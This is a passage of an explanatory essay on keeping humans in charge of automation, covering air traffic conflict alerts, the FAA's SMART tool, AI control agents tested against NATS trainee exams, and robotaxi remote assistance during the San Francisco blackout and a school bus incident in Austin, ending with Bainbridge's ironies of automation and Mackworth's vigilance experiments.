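Requiring the danger to appear on two radar updates in a row works well against false alarms caused by random radar noise. If the errors on each update were independent, the false alarm rate would drop from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, while sensitivity would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. But the requirement does little to prevent false alarms about flight A, which looks dangerous on every update for the same reason as it climbs towards 26,000 feet. Waiting for the second update also delays the warning by several seconds.

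Many unwanted alerts are correct. The program may be right that two aircraft will pass within the set distance, but the controller has already turned one of them or approved visual separation. These nuisance alerts tend to come when the controller is busiest, because the number of aircraft pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. If each alert takes five seconds to dismiss, 20 of them take 100 seconds.

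### Do controllers stop responding?

In a laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A controller who responded this way to the program above would ignore 19 alerts in 20, including most of the real ones.

Working controllers seem to do better. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 conflict alerts at American en route centres and found that 45 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

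This is probably because controllers can judge an alert by looking at the two aircraft, while participants in simple alarm experiments often have only the alarm to go on. An overloaded controller may have no time to look, which makes the result less reassuring. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, far more than 4.5 percent. En route controllers also work from radar, while a tower controller has to look away from the window or break off a radio call to check an alert. The study is good evidence that false alerts do not always lead controllers to neglect warnings, but it does not show what happens in a busy tower, where the NTSB's concern about desensitised controllers arose.

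Nuisance alerts can also do harm without changing how controllers respond, if they lead officials to switch the warnings off. In 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. Guam had a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, but the FAA had switched it off for almost all of the surrounding airspace to get rid of nuisance alerts, so the controller received no warning. The NTSB listed the FAA's decision among the contributing factors.

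A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set up a task force to find ways to improve the conflict alert. Based on the arithmetic, a louder or earlier alert would probably be a poor choice on its own, because it would draw more attention to the same mix of true and false warnings. Better information about where each aircraft is going would help more, because it can reduce false alerts and missed conflicts at the same time.

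### Planning hours ahead

A conflict alert warns that two aircraft may collide within a minute or two. Planning tools adjust schedules and routes hours or days earlier, and can reduce the traffic that reaches the controller. They are therefore a way to enforce the limits that the first view calls for.

The FAA's new planning tool is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). Air Space Intelligence, whose earlier software helps flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, is building it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. FAA head Bryan Bedford argues in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility has a unified view of the whole country's traffic, and that small changes to schedules and routes could prevent bottlenecks.

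SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers available, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. It compares expected demand with what airports and airspace can handle, then recommends different routes or departure times. An executive at the aerospace company Thales said in FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) that the FAA wants predictions from six months to a few hours ahead.

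A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) describes how FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act, and controllers continue to separate aircraft as before.

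In one case, a cargo flight from Tampa was due at Dallas-Fort Worth when demand exceeded the airport's capacity. SMART recommended a shorter route to the south, and the flight arrived 12 minutes early. AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* reports that the Transportation Department gave neither the date nor the operator. The department also did not say how many aircraft were due in the earlier slot, so the example does not show that anyone's workload fell.

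### The dispute over SMART

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Washington's three main airports, in a planned 90-day evaluation. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked it to stop. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that frontline safety workers had heard about the launch only days before, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety assessment, whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and which measurements the FAA would use to judge whether the evaluation had succeeded. They also warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations.

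Four days later, 23 House Democrats requested an audit of SMART and the wider traffic flow system it belongs to. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* quotes one of their worries, that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Language models are known for that fault, but Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. Its typical failure would be a wrong forecast, such as a storm arriving an hour earlier than predicted. Such an error is easier to recognise afterwards than a hallucination, but not necessarily when a manager has to accept or reject the advice.

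On 10 November, 50 days into the evaluation, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres. Officials told Davis's outlet that testing and staff training had come first. The agency said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. But Ryan (2026) points out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the agency's announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. In a further letter on 24 November, House Democrats asked for the data behind the expansion and, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, how facilities would manage if SMART failed.

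A telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART ran separately from the equipment in towers and en route centres, and that the FAA was still validating it with airlines. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he named no specific benchmarks when a congressman asked how the FAA would know SMART was ready to expand.

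Because SMART is separate from controllers' equipment, a fault in it cannot by itself change the radar picture or the clearance a controller gives. But a bad forecast that managers accept could still send too many flights into one sector, and the controller there would have to deal with them.

### Would SMART reduce controllers' workload?

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that SMART would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers". But the controllers' union said that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and "cannot speak to its effect on the air traffic control workforce" (Texas Public Radio, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

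The claim is plausible in principle. In the sector model by Welch and colleagues, 15 aircraft that take nine minutes to cross a small sector occupy about 93 percent of the controllers' time, before counting background work. If planners moved three of those aircraft to a quieter time or place, the figure would fall to 71 percent, below the model's 80 percent limit. Removing a fifth of the aircraft cuts the load by almost a quarter because the number of conflicts falls faster than the number of aircraft. The controller would have nothing extra to check, since specialists and managers would have reviewed the change hours earlier.

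Whether SMART has this effect depends on how the FAA uses the capacity it frees. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft among the benefits. If new flights fill the gaps, the peaks may be no lower and the quiet periods may shrink. More people would fly with fewer delays, but controllers would work as hard as before or harder.

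The published results don't show whether SMART reduces controllers' workload. Minutes and gallons saved per flight measure efficiency, and FedScoop reports that SMART is meant to cut delays rather than improve safety. The 180 flights come to fewer than four a day, probably too few to affect many controllers. The FAA has published no measurement of workload with and without SMART. It could start by comparing figures it already has, such as how often sectors exceed their alert thresholds, on similar days before and after the launch.

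Reducing peak traffic in high-altitude sectors might also do little to help tower controllers. FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that the first deployment would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Better-spaced arrivals would have helped the Washington tower in January 2025, but five of the controller's twelve aircraft were helicopters, which follow no airline schedule.

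### AI that gives the instructions

Tactical control means deciding what each aircraft should do in the next few minutes. If computers took over some of these decisions, they could directly relieve a controller at the busiest moment, but the controller would have much less time to catch a mistake.

The British Project Bluebird is developing AI agents for this work. Its partners are NATS (the country's main air traffic control provider), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (a national centre for AI research). The agents control simulated aircraft in a "digital twin", a computer model of British airspace.

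Hawk, one of the agents, follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with controllers and from training materials. Some rules keep aircraft apart and others shorten their routes. Falcon uses optimisation. It represents each flight as a series of points and altitudes, then repeatedly adjusts them, looking for a plan that is safe and efficient and that meets the agreed conditions for leaving the sector.

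Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested both agents against the course that NATS gives its new trainees. The course lasts five months and uses an invented sector called Medway. Developers could practise on about 30 of its exercises, but the final examinations stayed hidden. Each agent then controlled traffic in three examinations of 30 minutes while an instructor watched and graded it. A separate assessor read the reports and decided whether the agent's work was satisfactory in each of four areas:

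| Agent and date | Safe? | Controlled well? | Planned well? | Met agreements with other sectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved a good deal after its developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the developers had detailed comments from the first round and the second round seems to have used the same three exercises.

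The assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, but their verdict on safety also reflected whether the agents ensured separation, as NATS teaches trainees to do. Each instruction should leave the aircraft safe even if the controller never speaks to them again. For flights A and B, that means clearing A only to 26,000 feet until it has passed B. Telling A to climb quickly through B's altitude might also keep them apart, but only if the crew reacted promptly and the aircraft climbed as expected. The assessor counted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation, along with one unsafe clearance.

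That standard is especially important when the controller is overloaded. If every instruction is safe by itself, the controller can turn to another problem and forget the first pair for a minute without causing a collision. An agent whose instructions need follow-up creates the kind of work that people miss under pressure. If the six failures came from a single set of three runs, they occurred about once every 15 minutes. A supervising controller would not know in advance which instructions were faulty and would have to check them all.

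The grades are fairly dependable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means they ranked everything identically. They were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. But the task was easier than real control, because the agents sent instructions through software, so nobody could mishear them, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed beforehand.

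"Human-in-the-loop" in the title means that people graded the agents. No controller worked alongside Hawk or Falcon, and Carvell and colleagues did not measure a controller's workload. The experiment tested whether the agents can control traffic, so even a perfect score would not show whether their advice would help a busy controller.

### Checking a plan before using it

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, is designed to address the weakness the assessors found. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard simulates each plan before issuing any instructions.

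Mallard starts by giving every aircraft its most efficient route and simulating the sector up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard remedy, such as moving both to parallel lanes or changing an altitude, then simulates the whole sector again to check whether the remedy has created a conflict with a third aircraft. It keeps searching until it finds a plan that is safe for every aircraft, and repeats the whole process every few seconds.

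The search is manageable because Mallard works in airspace with fixed satellite-guided lanes and chooses among lanes, altitudes and speeds instead of searching every possible heading. Each instruction also comes from a recognised tactic for a particular conflict, so a controller can see the reason for it.

This could shorten the checking, since recognising a familiar solution is quicker than working through a strange one. But a controller who checks only whether the plan looks familiar is trusting the simulation to have covered everything else. Checking the plan independently means building up the same picture of the traffic that the controller would need to solve the problem, so it may save very little time.

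Kent and colleagues say that the lanes reduce the load on controllers because aircraft on predictable paths need less monitoring. This is a reasonable argument for the lanes, but controllers could use them without Mallard. They report early tests of whether Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified traffic and whether its reasoning matched that of experts. Those tests did not measure workload, and a full evaluation is still to come.

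### ARGOS

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, is developing a prototype called ARGOS. Carvell and colleagues consider it the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, though they reported in early 2026 that it was not yet in operation. ARGOS uses heuristics (practical rules for finding a good solution) rather than recent machine learning techniques.

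The effect of ARGOS on workload will depend heavily on which traffic Eurocontrol gives it. Simple traffic is the safest place to start, but controllers need the least help with it. If ARGOS handled only aircraft in level flight on quiet nights, controllers would have even less to do at a time when boredom is already a risk. If it handled the routine flights in a busy sector, controllers could have more time for the difficult ones, but only if they did not have to keep watching the routine flights too. Controllers who remain responsible for those flights will have good reason to keep watching them.

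Researchers could measure this by having controllers work the same simulated traffic with and without the advice, at light and heavy loads. They would need to record the time spent reading and checking suggestions as well as the time saved. No such comparison has yet been published for SMART, Hawk, Falcon, Mallard or ARGOS.

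## Third view: let one person supervise many automated vehicles

A controller who takes advice from a computer is still responsible for every flight, and so has to keep checking. By contrast, a driverless taxi or truck drives itself and requests help only when its software encounters a situation it cannot handle, such as an unusual road closure. Nobody has to monitor the vehicle between requests, so one person can answer requests from dozens of vehicles.

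Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has each person supervise many vehicles. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, compared with the Washington controller's twelve aircraft, although not all of the vehicles are on the road at once.

That month, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026). Their replies contain much of the case for this view. According to Waymo's reply, an agent typically spends only seconds on a request, then returns to a common pool and takes the next one from any vehicle. A tired agent can log out and the software sends the next request to another agent, whereas an outgoing tower controller first has to explain the traffic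 to a colleague. Adding an agent to the pool also avoids the extra coordination that splitting a sector creates.

The companies expect to need fewer people per vehicle as their software improves. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but it withholds the figures. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If software takes over the easy cases first, the remaining requests may also take longer to answer.

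People can still do things the vehicle cannot. After a Waymo car hit a child walking in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the vehicles and the agents together, so it does not show how much the agents contribute.

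Waymo's agents respond to requests from the vehicles' software, so they do not have to watch for rare failures, as the safety driver of the test car in the fatal 2018 Tempe crash had to. But if the software fails to recognise a problem, it sends no request and no agent steps in.

### Advice and remote driving

Waymo says that it has never used remote driving. Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, allows remote driving in rare cases. Its operators usually give advice, change the vehicle's path or send short commands, such as a nudge forwards or backwards. In its reply, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

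| | Waymo's remote assistance | Tesla's remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | The vehicle requests information or advice | Other remedies have failed and the vehicle's software grants access |
| What the person does | Answers a question or suggests a path | Controls the vehicle directly |
| Speed | The vehicle chooses | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then at most 10 mph |
| What the person needs to know | Enough of the scene to answer one question | Everything near the vehicle, from moment to moment |

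The boundary is less sharp than the companies imply. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The company said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

The two jobs make different demands on situation awareness. An assistant deciding whether a car may cross a lane marking needs to see the marking and the obstacle (Level 1) and understand why the road is blocked (Level 2). The vehicle does most of the projecting (Level 3), because it keeps tracking other traffic and can reject a path that has become unsafe. But the assistant has only a few seconds to see and understand the scene. A narrow question speeds this up, but the assistant may then look only for what the question mentions.

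A remote driver needs all three levels continuously, but can't feel the vehicle move and sees a slightly delayed picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 feet at 10 mph and almost 18 feet at 40 mph, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the danger. Tesla did not disclose its average delay, and the companies that did reported one-way averages ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

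Remote driving also takes far more of an operator's time than giving advice. An operator who spends ten minutes steering one vehicle cannot answer ten one-minute requests from others. If 5 percent of requests needed ten minutes of driving and the rest needed one minute of advice, the average request would take 1.45 minutes instead of 1, and the company would need about 45 percent more operators.

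The companies set their own limits on how long remote agents work, since no federal standards govern remote assistance. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Either schedule is hard to judge without knowing how busy the agents are, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help.

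### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the measure in the early 2000s from the time a vehicle can be left alone before it needs help (*N*) and the time a person needs to help it (*I*).

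While one vehicle runs alone for *N* minutes, the operator has time to help *N*/*I* others. Adding the first vehicle gives the fan-out:

*F* = *N*/*I* + 1

If a vehicle can run for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help ten others before the first one needs attention again, so the fan-out is 11. The operator is then busy all the time. The formula also assumes that the vehicles need help one at a time and that the operator switches between them without losing time.

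Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and Paul Mitchell relaxed the last two assumptions in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is helping another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of it and doesn't notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting, *W*, to the time each vehicle costs:

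*F* = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 11 to 10/2 + 1 = 6. (They count the time an operator needs to get reoriented after switching vehicles as part of *I*.)

While a vehicle waits in the queue, the operator is doing useful work elsewhere, but a vehicle the operator has lost track of may wait even when the operator has time to help. The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike because the vehicle is stuck either way. This makes sense for a drone burning fuel or a taxi blocking a junction, but it is too strict for a delivery robot that can wait harmlessly on a pavement.

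In simulations with several identical drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost awareness of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 percent. Waymo's system should avoid some of this waiting because the vehicle sends an explicit request and the software assigns it to a free agent, but the agent still has to understand an unfamiliar scene.

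### Several drones at once

A robotaxi can often stop while it waits for an answer. Waiting is harder for a drone, because one with rotors drains its battery while it hovers and one with fixed wings has to keep moving. A storm or an approaching rescue helicopter can also affect every drone in an area at once.

Under the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would let people routinely supervise automated drones flying beyond their sight. The proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in through simplified controls. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

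Under the FAA's proposed rule, a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones active. This limit applies to the company's fleet and does not establish how many drones one coordinator can handle when several need help. A presidential order in June 2025 called for a final rule within 240 days, but in early 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on how drones and other aircraft should detect and give way to each other. Until a final rule takes effect, companies depend on waivers and exemptions.

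Recent experiments have compared drones with ground vehicles or mixed them in one fleet. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants found the drone harder to monitor than the car, but they watched only one vehicle at a time. The results suggest that a coordinator may be able to manage fewer drones than cars, but the study gives no number for either. Participants also rated their awareness higher with only a vibrating vest than with only the screens.

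In military field exercises that ended in 2021, Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied one commander directing a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots among the buildings of a training site. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, often rose above the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. The commander gave tasks to groups of robots rather than helping each one in turn, so the simple fan-out formula does not apply. The method is also better suited to a swarm, where losing a few robots is acceptable, than to a fleet carrying passengers.

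### When many vehicles need help at once

Fan-out is an average, and a company can stay well below it for months before many vehicles need help at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and 20 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. If every vehicle sends a request after 120 minutes of driving, the agents receive about eight requests a minute, so about eight agents are busy at any moment. If the requests arrive randomly and independently, fewer than one request in a thousand has to wait.

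Now suppose something changes across the whole city and each vehicle needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The agents can answer only 20 requests a minute, so the queue grows until only 200 vehicles are driving (200/10 = 20 requests a minute). Another 20 are getting help, and the remaining 780 are in the queue. At 20 answers a minute, each waits 39 minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Agents busy | Vehicles driving | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
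|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 8 | 992 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 600 | 380 | 19 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 200 | 780 | 39 minutes |

The fan-out formula gives the same limit. If each vehicle runs alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, each agent can support 11 vehicles, so 20 agents can support 220 and cannot keep the other 780 moving.

The queue grows steadily once vehicles need help more often than every 49 minutes, which is only about two and a half times the normal rate. If the interval dropped suddenly from the normal 120 minutes to 10, then ten minutes later nearly half the fleet would be waiting for help. The company would need 91 agents to keep up, and by the time it had called them in, hundreds of vehicles could be stopped in the road.

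### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software asks a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow answers contributed to congestion on already jammed streets.

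At a state hearing in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a crowded merge, so the total overstates the number of stops at dark signals. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

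The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the emergency services two weeks later. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Waymo's filing together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
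| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a building fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their units on the way. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
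| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems. |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, which is hard to reconcile with the blocked street at the substation. But one car does not show that there was a backlog, and the agents may well have been keeping up until five o'clock.

Reports of problems peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. A queue of requests would produce this delay, since refusing new passengers does not free the cars that are already waiting, and a car returning to the depot may meet more dark signals. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty, how many requests they received or how long the answers took. If the 70 agents it reported in February were on duty and each request took a minute, 829 cars on the road at once would have kept them all busy if each car sent a request every 11 minutes. A car crossing a blacked-out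 city could meet many dark signals in that time.

The overload spread to Waymo's other staff. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. A passenger told Transport Topics that he had tried customer support for about three minutes, then got out and walked.

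The city found 42 separate reports of incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA concedes that it kept these records to run its services, not to study robotaxis, and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff put their other work ahead of writing reports.

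Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car could have been doing what its designers intended. Stopping to check is cautious for one car at one junction, but hundreds of cars doing so blocked ambulances.

More agents would have shortened the queue but not solved everything. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an agent cannot help a car that has lost its connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who answers requests one by one may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting. Somebody has to see the whole junction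 and decide which car should move first, which is much closer to a traffic controller's job.

### Changes since the outage

Waymo told the commission that its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can respond sooner. It said staff can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

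The second change should help more, because it reduces the demand. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, an alert would warn managers of a growing queue, but they would still need 91 agents to keep up. If each car requested help only once every 60 minutes, the original 20 agents could cope. However, agents would check fewer crossings, so the software would have to be right more often without them. Its 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that it can be, although agents may have confirmed many of them.

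Both changes address power cuts. Marking an area as blacked out might not solve the other problems that an earthquake or a flood would cause. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The city asked the commission to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them.

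Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a more general remedy. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will bring in more of them, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The last of these measures applies the first view's traffic limit to a fleet. Like the sector limits, it works best if managers act early, because a car already waiting at a junction still needs an answer from an agent.

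California has since tightened its rules. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The DMV can limit fleet sizes and has set training and licensing standards for remote drivers and assistants. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

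The 30-second rule directly addresses the calls on hold, provided that the person who answers can get the car moved. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the two-minute limit requires the company only to issue the direction to its fleet. A car that is boxed in by traffic or has no connection may not be able to follow it.

Growth could make these surges easier or harder to absorb. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts Waymo's expansion at 15 American cities by August. A larger pool of agents can help one city through a blackout while the others are quiet, if enough of the agents have the right training. It helps less when a software fault affects every city at once.

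### A quick answer that was wrong

Queue times measure only how long vehicles wait, and a company could shorten them by having its agents answer faster. A case in Austin shows why answering quickly is not enough. Texas officials had reported that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

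NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but did not hit anyone.

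The car had stopped correctly, and a remote agent's answer led it to break the law. This account is preliminary and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so nobody outside the investigation knows what the agent saw or how long they looked. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection might have shown the agent an outdated picture. Waymo's typical delay for agents in the United States is about 150 milliseconds, which is too short to explain the mistake by itself because the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car moved off. The office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one, but this agent was in Michigan.

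The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, and his office thinks this case casts doubt on that. The assurance is more plausible when the car's own sensors can check the advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the software relied on the agent to settle a question it needed help with, and it had no obvious way to detect a wrong answer. A second agent could have checked the answer, though this would double the work for such questions. The software could also have kept the car stopped whenever its own evidence of a school bus was strong, regardless of the agent's answer.

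Waymo says that it measures its agents on correctness as well as handling time, and that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. It has not published an error rate. If the 1,000 vehicles in the example each sent a request every two hours around the clock, agents would receive about 12,000 requests a day. Even if they answered 99.9 percent correctly, they would give about 12 wrong answers a day. Most of these might concern something harmless, such as whether a passenger had left litter on the seat, so the company would need to know how often agents err on the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

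## Fourth view: do not rely on a human monitor as the safeguard

Holders of the fourth view think that people who have to notice problems without a prompt will miss too many, however well a company trains them. The supervisor in the Washington tower was in this position, and so is the safety driver in a test car, whereas the remote agent in Austin had a question to answer. Holders of this view want the last safeguard to work even when nobody is paying attention.

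On this view, designers should not count a person who watches for rare failures as a dependable layer of protection. People may still be needed to reroute traffic, talk to passengers or repair a fault.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of the argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the cockpit. She begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually including dealing with abnormal conditions. They also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

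Automation takes away the practice operators need to take over control. Manual skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. When they take over, they also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, but may be out of practice and does not have that time to prepare.

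A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more into account, so the person monitoring it cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The controller at Überlingen did not know that his visual alert was off.

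Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can stop. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, the plant should shut itself down. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is wrong and act. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. She says the plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable. For the remaining operators, she recommends regular manual control or simulator practice, and adds that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience.

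### Experiments on watching for rare events

Bainbridge calls it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely events for more than about half an hour. She relies on experiments by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in one-second steps. Participants had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second, 27 percent in the third, and 28 percent in the fourth.

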